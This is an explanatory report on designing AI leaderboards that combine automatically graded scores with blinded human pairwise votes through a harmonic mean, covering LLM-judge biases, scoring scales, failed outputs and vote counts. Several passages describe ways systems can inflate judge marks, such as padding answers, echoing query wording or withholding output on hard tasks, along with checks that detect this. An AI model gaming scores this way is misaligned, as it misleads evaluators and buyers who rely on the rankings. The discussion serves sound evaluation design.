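# Combining automatic scores and randomised human comparisons in a harmonic-mean leaderboard

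## What automatic grading and human comparison each measure

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by score. Most scores come from either automatic grading or human comparison. In automatic grading, software marks each system's output by running tests on it, measuring its similarity to a reference answer, or having another AI model judge it. In human comparison, people look at two systems' outputs for the same task and choose the better one. Some evaluations collect both kinds of score, and their organisers must then decide how to combine them into one ranking. One option is the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower score than to the higher one.

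Whether a ranking is good depends on its use. Buyers want to choose a system, and Arena (2026), which ranks models by its visitors' votes, recommends one as a "daily driver" because it comes near the best at a tenth of the price. People who follow the progress of the field need a stable scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a test-based index, held back changes to it while several major models came out. Developers also treat a leaderboard as a target. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses Arena and that Arena's paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The team behind Copilot Arena, which shows programmers two unlabelled code suggestions and records their choice, hopes that the votes will help developers improve their assistants, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena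 helps rank real world LLM coding abilities*. But developers will also find ways to raise the score without helping anyone, so 60% of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October rests on private questions or withheld answers.

### One web page, graded twice

Suppose the task is to build a web page for a bakery, with a menu and a form for ordering a cake. The most direct way to grade it automatically is to have a program open the page in a browser, fill in the form and record whether the order goes through. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write web applications, grades this way, giving 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure. Its developers had people review 300 of these test runs without seeing the program's marks. On the 100 tests of single functions, the human and automatic marks were identical 87 times and averaged 0.775 and 0.770 respectively.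 On integration tests, which check that parts of an application work together, the program gave higher marks on average than the reviewers (0.770 against 0.720).

If a designer has drawn the page, a reference metric can measure how closely the system's version resembles the drawing. *1D-Bench* (2026) averages this similarity over the pages that display, then multiplies the average by the fraction of all pages that display. A system with an average similarity of 0.8 whose code fails to display one time in ten scores 0.72.

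The third instrument is an LLM judge, a language model asked to mark an output or to choose the better of two. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) calls these modes pointwise and pairwise. In pairwise mode, the organiser has to put every question to the judge twice, with the outputs swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. A system's automatic score, A, is its average mark from whichever instrument the evaluation uses, on a scale from 0 (total failure) to 1 (the maximum).

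People can compare versions of the same bakery page without a test script. On the WebDev Arena site, a visitor types a request, two randomly chosen models write the code, and the visitor sees both finished pages side by side and picks one (Willison, *WebDev Arena*). A comparison round is a batch of such judgements in which the task, the pair of systems and the side of the screen for each page are chosen at random, and the voters do not know which system made which page. Some rounds also allow a tie. *WebViSE* (2026), a study of website generation, let its judges choose "No Preference" when both sites were satisfactory or both were poor.

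### Costs and blind spots

Once someone has written the tests, the expense of automatic grading is mostly computing time. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through one version of the Artificial Analysis index cost $3,013.30, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. Human comparisons need many votes to produce precise ratings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of Arena's boards, lists a margin of ±10 rating points for a model with 4,262 votes and ±3 for one with 84,188, so about twenty times the votes cut the margin to roughly a third. Arena has more than nine million votes on its text board, but a team that has to recruit its own judges usually can't collect enough for margins that narrow.

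Tests cover only what their author thought of. The bakery page could pass them all with grey text on a grey background. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding documents as web pages, adds human comparisons because objective metrics miss how errors look to a reader. Tests also become less useful once the best models have saturated them, which is why Artificial Analysis dropped a well-known set of science questions in September 2026. High scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own test-based index.

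Voters judge what they notice. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compared its automatic score for web applications with human votes on 197 pairs, and the two agreed on 168, or 85.3%. They disagreed on only one of the 50 pairs with the widest gap in automatic score. In that pair, the human chose a polished-looking application that crashed when the user tried its main function over a plainer one that worked. An LLM judge may share this weakness. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which uses a model to grade web pages, found that its judge, like people, had trouble telling a page that looks complete from one that functions.

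A vote also doesn't measure how good either page is on its own. Two excellent bakery pages can tie, and so can two broken ones, so a win rate describes a system only relative to the opponents it faced.

### A stand-in for preference, or a separate property

An automatic score can relate to human preference in two ways, and each requires a different method of combining the numbers.

The automatic score may be a stand-in for human votes. The organisers want to know what people prefer but cannot afford enough votes, so they ask an LLM judge to predict them. Gao and colleagues study such rankings, treating the human ranking from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) as the truth. The popular automatic rankings match it well overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 (1 would be the identical order). The match is much worse among systems of similar strength, where readers most need a leaderboard.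 Noise in the human votes is unlikely to explain this, because Gao and colleagues kept only pairs that the votes had clearly separated.

The automatic score may instead measure a different property, such as correctness. For example, votes for the bakery page's typography don't affect whether its order form works.

How to interpret the crashing application depends on what the automatic score was meant to do. If it was meant to predict votes, the score was wrong, and the organisers should use human votes to correct it, which this report calls calibration. If it was meant to measure whether software works, the score was correct, and adjusting it towards the votes would raise the mark of a program that crashes. The opposite error is to average a score meant to predict votes with the votes themselves. This counts preference twice, the second time with the judge's mistakes included, and makes the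 average look like a combination of two independent findings.

A high correlation between automatic scores and human votes does not show whether the score is a stand-in for the votes or measures something else. The score in *WebCraftBench* agrees with voters 85% of the time even though it is based on checking applications as a software tester would, presumably because people tend to like applications that work. A better test is whether the organisers would still use the automatic score if they had unlimited free votes. If they would, it measures something else and averaging the two makes sense; otherwise, it is a stand-in.

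Many scores mix correctness with preference. An LLM judge told to rate a page's "overall quality" will reward working buttons and pleasant colours in unknown proportions. The cleanest remedy is to separate the questions before grading, much as the human raters for *Cookie-Bench* marked functionality and aesthetics on separate scales. Human labels can also provide evidence about either correctness or preference, depending on the question. The reviewers for *EvoWeb* judged whether a test had passed, which checks a measure of correctness. Asking them which application they liked better would have provided evidence about preference instead.

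### How far the public boards disagree

If the two kinds of evidence always gave the same order, nobody would need to combine them. In early November 2026 they did not. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, set the Artificial Analysis index beside Arena's board for text conversations:

| System | Place on the test-based index | Place on the human-vote board |
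|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 24 |
| Muse Wonder | 8 | 3 |

GPT-6 Astra also led Epoch AI's index when Lee analysed its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so its high place on tests was not specific to one index. Newer models still rank differently on tests and in human comparisons. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the test-based index, with Gemini 4 Carbon behind it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On Arena's text board of 22 November, Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. The margins of error that IT之家 lists for the two models that week do not overlap.

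These places exaggerate the disagreement in one respect, because on a crowded board a system can drop thirty places and still be chosen nearly as often as the winner. Arena's ratings follow the Elo scale from chess, on which a difference in points corresponds to a chance of winning. In the same week, 45 points separated first place from thirtieth, so on the usual conversion the leader would win about 56 of 100 decisive votes between the two.

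The boards also cover different tasks. The index gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, while Arena's text board covers everyday chat. On Arena's separate board for web pages, where people also vote, Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra fifth and GPT-6 Astra seventh. Some of the gap between third place and thirty-sixth must therefore come from the difference in tasks rather than from a conflict between tests and people. A combined leaderboard should take both scores from the same tasks. It also needs to put them on a common scale because, as Souissi notes, index points and Arena points do not convert into each other.

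### Scores and comparisons on the same data

Public leaderboards differ in their tasks, judges and arithmetic, but Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) isolated the effect of the arithmetic in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. They used existing outputs from two text-classification tasks and one text-generation task to rank systems in two ways. The first used a global score, such as accuracy or the number of edits needed to reach the right answer. The second compared pairs of systems on individual items, gave the win to the output closer to the right answer, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This statistical model gives each system a strength, and the difference between two systems' strengths determines the probability that one beats the other. No people voted, so any difference between the rankings came from the method.

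Global scores gave the more reliable overall order and needed less data, but a few large errors could greatly worsen a system's score. In one experiment, Levtsov and Ustalov attached long random strings to 5% of each text generator's outputs. The best system's average distance from the right answer rose from 162 edits to 273, which put its damaged version behind the undamaged runner-up. In the pairwise ranking, the damaged version stayed second, behind the undamaged original, because a disastrous answer loses one comparison just as a slightly worse answer does. Levtsov and Ustalov count this partly as a strength, because comparisons identify good systems that a global score undervalues. It is a serious defect for a bakery that loses one order in twenty, and they too advise using several metrics where such errors occur.

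Pairwise ranking also had failures. In a toxic-comment detection task where the more confident system won each comparison, the least accurate of nine systems came first because it always answered with complete certainty. Three simulated systems that guessed at random were equal on every global score, but the pairwise method still favoured one. Frequent ties also raised the number of comparisons needed for a stable order, although in a simulation on the text-generation data the ranking held up well with half of all comparisons tied.

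Levtsov and Ustalov recommend global scores where quality is easy to define, and comparisons where it is not, as with free text. A web page has both sorts of quality. Their three datasets predate the wide use of large language models, and human voters may make errors that a comparison against a known answer cannot, so the exact figures should not be applied to a present-day leaderboard. The difference in how the two methods treat rare failures is likely to remain, because the size of an error affects an average but not a win count.

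### The combined score

On the human side, the counterpart of A is the preference score, P: a system's expected win rate against the average opponent in the pool, from 0 to 1, with ties counted as half a win. The combined score H is the harmonic mean of the two:

H = 2AP / (A + P)

A system that passes 90% of the tests on its bakery pages but wins only half of its comparisons has A = 0.9 and P = 0.5, so H is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64. A rival with 0.7 on both scores has an H of 0.70 and ranks higher. Both systems have an ordinary average of 0.7, but the harmonic mean is lower when one score is high and the other is low.

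The work runs in this order:

1. Fix the tasks, collect every system's outputs and grade them by machine to obtain A.
2. Run a comparison round on outputs from the same tasks.
3. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and convert the strengths into P.
4. If an LLM judge stands in for voters on the items they did not see, calibrate its verdicts against the votes before they count towards P.
5. Compute H for each system.
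6. Publish the ranking with a rank interval for every system, the range of places that the data allow for it.

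## Producing an automatic score fit to be combined

An automatic score can rank systems correctly and still be unfit for the harmonic mean, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one system has A = 0.4 and P = 0.6, and another has A = 0.6 and P = 0.4. Both have an H of 0.48. If a generous grader adds 0.2 to both automatic scores, their order on A stays the same, but the first system's H rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.53. Organisers need to consider this when choosing what to grade, which grader to use, what scale to mark on and how to average the marks.

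### What to grade

The automatic score should be based on what the user receives, which for the bakery task is the page as it appears in a browser. *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a web design benchmark, gives each model a written request along with the text and images for a page, then opens the resulting code in a browser and grades a screenshot. A screenshot is enough to judge how the page looks, but organisers who also care whether the order form works still need browser tests.

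Leaderboard builders also have to fix each system's settings. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran the same models on *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, with different allowances for reasoning before answering. In several model families, the performance gap between the lowest and highest allowance was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring families. The software around a model can also change its ranking. When Deng and colleagues let seven models write and revise their pages inside the coding tool Claude Code, Qwen3.7-Plus rose from seventh place to third. A leaderboard entry should therefore name the model, its settings and any tool it used, and the human round should use the same outputs that the machine graded.

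### Choosing the grader

A program is usually the better grader for properties it can check directly, because it gives the same output the same mark every time. An LLM judge can grade the other properties, such as whether a menu is easy to read. The judge needs a written rubric that explains what earns each mark.

Elaborate ways of using a rubric seldom help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared five methods. The simplest put the whole rubric into one request. The others had a model rewrite the rubric, graded listed elements one at a time, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or tuned the prompt automatically on synthetic examples. The paper tested the methods with five models on school essays, biology answers, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests, all of which experts had already graded.

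The single request was the most reliable method. Compared with a weaker baseline judge, it cut the average error by up to 9 percentage points on the DNA orders and by 21 to 25 points on the harmful requests. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1 missed the expert grade by an average of 9.8% of the scale with the plain rubric and 46.9% with the automatically tuned prompt. The tuning may have fitted the synthetic examples too closely. GPT-4.1 also graded essays slightly more accurately than three non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Its lead over three non-experts on the biology answers could have been due to chance.

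Grading one element at a time helped some weaker judges. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1 did no better with it. Dev and colleagues tested only older models without extended reasoning, so current judges probably need it less. Splitting a rubric can also let a reader see where an answer lost marks. In *GIM*, experts wrote a median of six criteria for each rubric-graded problem, and the judge marks each criterion separately, so one pass through the benchmark takes more than 4,000 judge requests.

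If the automatic score is a stand-in for human votes, the grader should also order systems as people do. Gao and colleagues had 12 models judge 18 systems on two sets of prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. On the set called Arena Hard, four of the judges produced these rank correlations:

| Judge | Average of single marks | Single marks converted to wins | Direct comparisons |
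|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

The last two columns use the Bradley–Terry model to turn wins into a ranking. Ranking systems by their share of wins gave the same correlations for these judges, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters when every system is compared with every other. The question format matters more. Llama did far better when comparing two answers than when marking one at a time, though the two strong judges did about as well with either format.

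Converting marks to wins does not reliably fix a weak judge. On the Alpaca Eval prompts, it raised Llama's correlation from 0.56 to 0.88, because most of Llama's marks were nearly identical and comparing them prompt by prompt preserved the small differences. On Arena Hard, however, it made Mixtral a much worse judge. Asking judges for finer verdicts, such as "much better" or "slightly better", usually made them worse too. On Alpaca Eval, it lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.88 to 0.66.

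A strong judge that marks each output separately is usually the best source of automatic scores for a combined leaderboard. Even a win rate of 0% doesn't mean total failure, and a win rate can be high when the work is mediocre. In *AUV-BENCH*, the model Kimi-K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons with pages that averaged 3.18 out of 5. Separate marking also requires fewer judgements, since grading 18 systems on 200 tasks takes 3,600 marks, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 61,200 verdicts.

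Organisers should test the judge on systems of similar strength before they trust a high overall correlation. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with the human order fell by 25 points among systems whose Arena ratings were within about 40 points of each other. A judge's accuracy on individual verdicts is only a rough guide to how well it ranks systems, so organisers need to check the ranking itself. The judges in this study date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, but organisers need to check that too.

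### How LLM judges go wrong

The order in which a judge sees two outputs can change many of its verdicts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. Each model was asked to choose the more relevant of two search results that human assessors had graded differently. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs. When the two verdicts agreed, they matched the human grades 85% to 93% of the time.

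Averaging the verdicts from both presentation orders gives a system 1 for winning twice and 0.5 for winning once. Keeping only the confident verdicts would not work, because in about three quarters of the pairs where the two verdicts contradicted each other, the model had given more than 95% probability to each. Organisers should also publish the share of reversed verdicts, because averaging removes the advantage of position but can't make the model better at telling the systems apart.

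Judges also tend to score too high. When Yu and colleagues asked models to label search results as relevant or not relevant, the models overrated 19% to 45% of the results and underrated only 2% to 11%. On a four-grade scale, they overrated 45% to 67%. Most of these errors were mild, with irrelevant results getting a middle grade rather than the top one.

Larger models can also mark too generously. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects of design, and its marks averaged 0.81 higher than those of professional designers. The excess ranged from 0.50 for layout to 1.07 for the match between images and text, so subtracting one constant would not have corrected every aspect. They used the designers' ratings to fit a separate conversion for each aspect, which removed the average excess and cut the typical error from 0.95 to 0.61. But the rank correlation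 with the designers fell from 0.57 to 0.51, mainly because the conversion created ties. The designers often disagreed among themselves, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

Some judges are more generous than others. Patel and colleagues had five models grade the same answers and found that their average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. The order of the systems barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.996 between judges, because each judge was about equally strict or generous with every system. The danger comes when organisers grade old entries with one judge and new entries with another. *GIM* deals with this by fitting the model

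y = a(θ − b) + γ

Here y is the mark after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale, θ is the system's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones, and γ is the judge's generosity. After subtracting γ, Patel and colleagues could use any one of the five judges alone and place every system within three ranks of its position on the joint scale. The correction does not work for a new judge whose γ has not been measured, so organisers who replace a judge have to grade a common set of outputs with both the old and the new one.

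Correcting for a judge's generosity can't remove its favouritism towards particular systems. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models give unusually high marks to their own text. Grading a sample with a second judge from another developer helps to expose such favouritism, because it raises some systems' marks much more than others', whereas generosity raises them all.

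### A scale with a true zero

The range of available marks also affects how closely model judges agree with human ones. Li and colleagues asked six models and 12 graduate students to mark the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the average human mark and the average model mark with a statistic that penalises differences in the level of the marks as well as their order. On this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

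This is weak evidence for preferring 0–5 on a new task. The lead over 0–100 was small, each of the six benchmarks supplied only 25 items, and the best scale varied by task, with 0–10 best for open-ended chat answers and 0–100 best for judging sentence similarity. The evidence against mixing scales is stronger. After Li and colleagues converted each model's marks to a common range, its marks from the three scales agreed well on toxicity (0.95 on average) but less well on chat answers (0.74). Organisers should test a few scales on their own tasks, then keep one.

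They should also check agreement separately for each kind of task. The six-model panel's reliability was 0.94 over all items on the 0–5 scale, but only 0.57 on summaries, where the human panel reached 0.93.

Whatever the range, zero has to mean total failure, because the harmonic mean depends on ratios, and a score of 0.4 is twice as good as 0.2 only if both are measured from total failure. Many rubrics run from 1 to 5. If the organisers divide by 5, a system that earns the lowest mark on every task still has A = 0.2. With P = 0.5, its H would be 0.29 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 from the mark and then dividing by 4 fixes this if the lowest mark means the output is worthless.

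Another solution is to use the scale in *AUV-BENCH*, which scores a page from 1 to 5 if it displays and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by 5 then gives a failed page 0 and the ugliest working page 0.2. This suits the bakery, which can still sell cakes through an ugly page.

Ability estimates like those in *GIM* cannot go directly into the harmonic mean. They run from about −1.7 to 1.7, and zero indicates a middling system rather than a useless one. Organisers who use these estimates should first convert each one into the average mark it predicts on the full list of tasks.

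### Counting failed outputs

An output that fails to run or display has to count as a zero in the average. If a system attempts 200 tasks, 20 of its pages fail to open, and the other 180 average 0.70, its score is 126/200, or 0.63.

| Treatment of the 20 failures | Sum of marks | Divided by | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as zero | 126 | 200 | 0.63 |
| Dropped | 126 | 180 | 0.70 |

A rival whose 200 pages all open and average 0.66 ranks above this system if failures count, and below it if they don't. Dropping failures can also lower a system's score when the system improves. If the developers repair the 20 broken pages and each earns 0.40, the sum of marks rises to 134. The score with failures counted rises from 0.63 to 0.67, but the score with failures dropped falls from 0.70 to 0.67. If failures are dropped, developers could even raise their score by having their system return nothing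 on the tasks it does worst.

Deng and colleagues avoid this by dividing every model's total by the same number of tasks. The small model MiniCPM-V-4.6 averaged 0.53 in *AUV-BENCH*. A page that displays scores at least 1, so at least 47% of the model's pages must have failed to display. If the failed pages had been left out, its average would have been at least 1. Similarly, in the benchmark's pairwise comparisons, a page that displays beats one that does not, and neither model gets credit if both fail.

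The argument for leaving out some failures is that they may have nothing to do with the system's quality. In *GIM*, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer more often at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below. This pushed its plain average down from 0.620 to 0.616, although its answers were at least as good wherever both settings succeeded. Patel and colleagues therefore treat requests as missing if they still fail after several retries and a second attempt later. Their statistical model accounts for the difficulty of the missing problems, whereas a plain average would rise whenever a hard task dropped out.

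Their rule is still too lenient for a leaderboard meant to guide buyers. It covers rate limits and server errors, which may be the evaluator's bad luck, but also answers that exceed the model's memory limit, which customers would encounter too. Organisers should rerun a task when their own equipment or connection failed, and give zero when the system reached the published limit on time or length. If five of the 20 failures in the example came from the organisers' server, and the reruns average 0.70, A becomes 0.65. If organisers can't rerun a task, they should drop it for every system. They should also set these rules before seeing the results, and publish each system's number of failures.

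### Averaging the marks

The organisers should average the checks within each task, then average the task scores to get the system's score. If the order-form task has 30 checks and the menu task has three, pooling all 33 gives the order form ten times the menu's weight. The organisers should choose the weights within each task deliberately and weight the tasks equally unless they have a reason not to.

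The final step should use a mean, because a median hides occasional severe failures. In the example above, the 20 failed pages would barely change the median. A median can also discard most of the information in a weak judge's scores. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge on Alpaca Eval, Gao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 using the mean and 0.18 using the median.

Weighting marks by the judge's confidence is risky because a hesitant judge lowers the score of good work. *GIM* multiplies each criterion's mark by the judge's reported confidence, then divides the total by the number of criteria. An answer that meets every criterion therefore scores only 0.8 if the judge reports 80% confidence throughout. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong verdicts. They used small models and measured the probability of each answer rather than a stated confidence,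 but their result is reason enough to prefer unweighted marks until a test on the leaderboard's own tasks supports the weighting.

A system can also give different answers to the same request. Patel and colleagues ran most systems five times on each problem and found that a single run sometimes differed enough from the average to change a system's place on the leaderboard. Where the budget allows, organisers should average several runs of each task and never keep only the best one.

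### Higher marks for the same output

Developers can raise a judge's marks by changing features that it rewards but users don't need, such as length. Yu and colleagues had a model shorten and lengthen search results without changing their meaning. Shorter versions consistently received lower marks. Lengthening raised the marks of results that had scored badly, but could lower the marks of those that had scored well. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which irrelevant passages received higher marks because they contained words from the query. A developer could exploit these tendencies by training a system to pad its answers or repeat the wording of the request.

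A private set of tasks does not reveal whether a system gains marks through tricks such as padding, because the same judge would reward them there too. The direct check is to edit a sample of outputs in ways that should not affect quality, such as removing padding or repeated phrases, and have the judge mark them again without being told which version it has. If one system loses far more marks than the others, its score depended on the features that were edited. A new version of a system is also suspect if it gains marks from the judge but does no better on program-run tests or in human comparisons.

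It is just as useful to add a real fault and check that the mark falls, because a judge that ignores padding may also ignore faults. Deng and colleagues damaged the design of web pages, for example their spacing or typography, and had two Qwen models mark the pages before and after. One model gave the same overall mark both times for 83.5% of the pages, and the other did so for 86.4%.

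## Running a randomised round of human comparisons

Unlike an automatic score, which depends only on a system's own outputs, a preference score also depends on the opponents, tasks and voters. Organisers can change a system's win rate by choosing any of these by hand. A comparison round therefore chooses them at random and hides anything that might sway the voters.

| Step | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves |
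|---|---|---|
| Draw the task at random | Hand-picked examples | Gaps in the task list |
| Draw the pair at random | Easy opponents | Dependence on which systems are in the pool |
| Draw the side at random | An advantage from screen position | Noise from voters who favour one side |
| Hide names and automatic scores | The pull of reputation and of the machine's verdict | Recognisable house styles |
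| Offer "tie" and "both bad" | Forced guesses | Different ideas of what counts as a tie |
| Plant hidden repeats | None, but they measure inconsistency | Tastes that voters hold consistently |

### Drawing tasks, pairs and sides

For each vote, a program should randomly draw a task from the list used for the automatic scores, then two systems, then the side of the screen for each output. People and LLM judges both tend to favour one position. Organisers can ask an LLM judge the same question twice with the outputs swapped, but a person may remember their first answer. Randomising the sides spreads the bias evenly across systems but doesn't remove it. If one voter in ten always clicks on the left, a system that attentive voters choose 68% of the time will win about 66% of its votes.

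In a small round, chance can leave some pairs with very few votes, so it is better to balance the pairs and randomise the rest. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI agents that make videos by writing code, and balanced the pairs of agents across 239 tasks. *WorldJen* (2026) compared every pair of six video generators on each of 50 prompts. This gave 15 pairs and 750 comparisons, on which seven annotators cast 2,696 votes. Covering every comparison in a leaderboard with 20 systems and 200 tasks would take 38,000 comparisons, so most rounds have to sample.

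The voting site should reveal the systems' names only after it has stored the vote. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule on a site where people play two browser games that AI agents built from the same brief, then vote for the better one. Even with the names hidden, a voter may recognise a system's style, and a determined supporter can still vote for it. Voters should not see the automatic scores either, because the scores might influence their votes, and A and P would then no longer be separate evidence.

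### Ties and pairs where both outputs are bad

Voters need a way to declare a tie, or those who see no difference will guess. The number of ties depends heavily on the question. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which people talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and then compared them. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for the overall winner, but 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The chatbots may have been equally safe, or safety may not have come up in most conversations. If a leaderboard needs one preference score, its organisers should ask voters for one overall choice and treat answers to narrower questions as extra information.

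Diao and colleagues fitted their model only to decisive votes rather than counting ties as half-wins, which exaggerates the gap between systems. A system that wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40 has a win rate of 0.60 if ties count as half-wins and 0.67 if they are excluded. The lower figure is a better guide for a buyer, who would have been equally happy with either system in 40 of the 100 cases.

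Bai and colleagues also count a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, but record it separately from an ordinary tie. This is worth copying, because a preference score cannot show that everything in the pool is poor. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people compared simulated robot scenes that coding agents had built from video recordings, and called both scenes poor in 28% of judgements.

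The automatic score may not reveal the problem either. In *VibeVideoBench*, the LLM judges gave an average of 3.81 out of 5 to videos in pairs that annotators marked as both bad, and 3.83 to videos in pairs with a clear winner. Organisers should therefore publish the share of each system's comparisons that ended in "both bad".

### Hidden repeats

To check how consistent voters are, organisers can show some of them the same comparison again later in the session, with the sides swapped. Tang and colleagues included 12 such repeats in their benchmark, Video2World, and the rater gave the same answer in 8. This result is a reason for concern but not a precise estimate, because so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 86%. Different raters disagreed more, with all three giving the same answer on only 31 of the 81 comparisons they each judged.

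Inconsistency pulls every preference score towards 0.5. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and that on each vote a person clicks against their own settled preference with probability e. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 8 in 12 implies that e is about 0.21. A system that 60% of people really prefer would then win only 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 56%, of the votes. The systems stay in the same order, but organisers need roughly three times as many votes to detect the lead.

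Agreement among people is also a useful baseline for judging an automatic score. In *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos made of several shots, one annotator's choice predicted another's 77% of the time. The benchmark's automatic score picked the preferred video in 67% of the decisive votes, which is respectable given how often annotators disagreed.

Organisers shouldn't discard voters merely for changing their minds, because even careful voters will sometimes reverse their choice when a pair is close. If organisers want to exclude careless voters, they should write the rule before the round and base it on obvious signs, such as clicking the same side every time.

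### Tastes that randomisation cannot remove

A voter can be attentive, consistent and blind to the systems' names and still reward something the organisers did not mean to measure. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this with pictures of faces. They asked people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, although half were real photographs. The 47 participants whose answers counted also rated how attractive each face was.

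The cleanest evidence comes from the real photographs, since no image generator could have made one worse than another. Participants tended to rank a photograph higher when they found the person in it more attractive. This happened when the instructions asked about "aesthetic preference" and, to a lesser extent, when they asked about "image fidelity/quality".

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two entrants, one supplying attractive AI-generated faces and the other less attractive real ones. The AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of the votes. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The first simulation matched faces with very different average ratings (68 and 34 out of 100), so 124 points is closer to a worst case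 than to the error on a real image leaderboard.

Collecting more votes would only measure the bias more precisely. Asking about quality instead of taste helps a little. In the simulation, the lead was 131 points under the aesthetic instruction and 117 under the fidelity one. A stronger remedy is to keep the tempting feature the same for both systems. For the bakery page, organisers can give every system the same photographs, so that no page wins because of its pictures.

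### How many votes one pair needs

Suppose organisers want to know whether voters really prefer one system to another. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of finding a real one. If the better system's true share of decisive votes is p, the number of votes they need is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

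The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between the two directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is about 780.

| True share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many votes, so a small round can separate good systems from bad ones but not close rivals. In *VibeVideoBench*, the leader, GPT-6 Astra, won 78% of its decisive votes, with an error range of 64% to 88%. The data were consistent with it ranking anywhere from first to third, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranking anywhere from first to fifth. But the two weakest systems were clearly below the other seven.

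The formula counts only decisive votes. To get 780 of them, organisers need about 870 comparisons if 10% end in ties and more than 2,200 if 65% do.

It also assumes that the votes are independent, which they aren't if the same people vote many times. A common correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's votes. With 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.05, the required number of votes nearly doubles, to about 1,520. It is therefore better to recruit many people for a few votes each than a few people for many. Votes on the same task are correlated in a similar way.

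*WorldJen* calculated its error bars by repeatedly resampling its 2,696 votes. The model LTX-2 received a rating of 1479, with an interval from 1460 to 1500. But only seven people voted, casting an average of 385 votes each. The interval shows how precisely the study measured those seven people's preferences, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for how seven other people might have voted. Resampling whole voters instead of single votes accounts for this.

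Organisers should also fix the number of votes in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop as soon as it looks significant, the risk of a false finding rises well above 5%.

### From votes to preference scores

A leaderboard does not need 780 votes for every pair, because the Bradley–Terry model combines evidence across opponents. If X usually beats Y, and Y usually beats Z, those votes also provide information about X and Z. If θ is a system's strength, the chance that system i beats system j is

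P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 0.5 chance of winning, and a system whose strength is higher by 1 has a 0.73 chance. The chance depends only on the difference in strength, so organisers can choose the zero point freely, often by making the strengths add up to zero.

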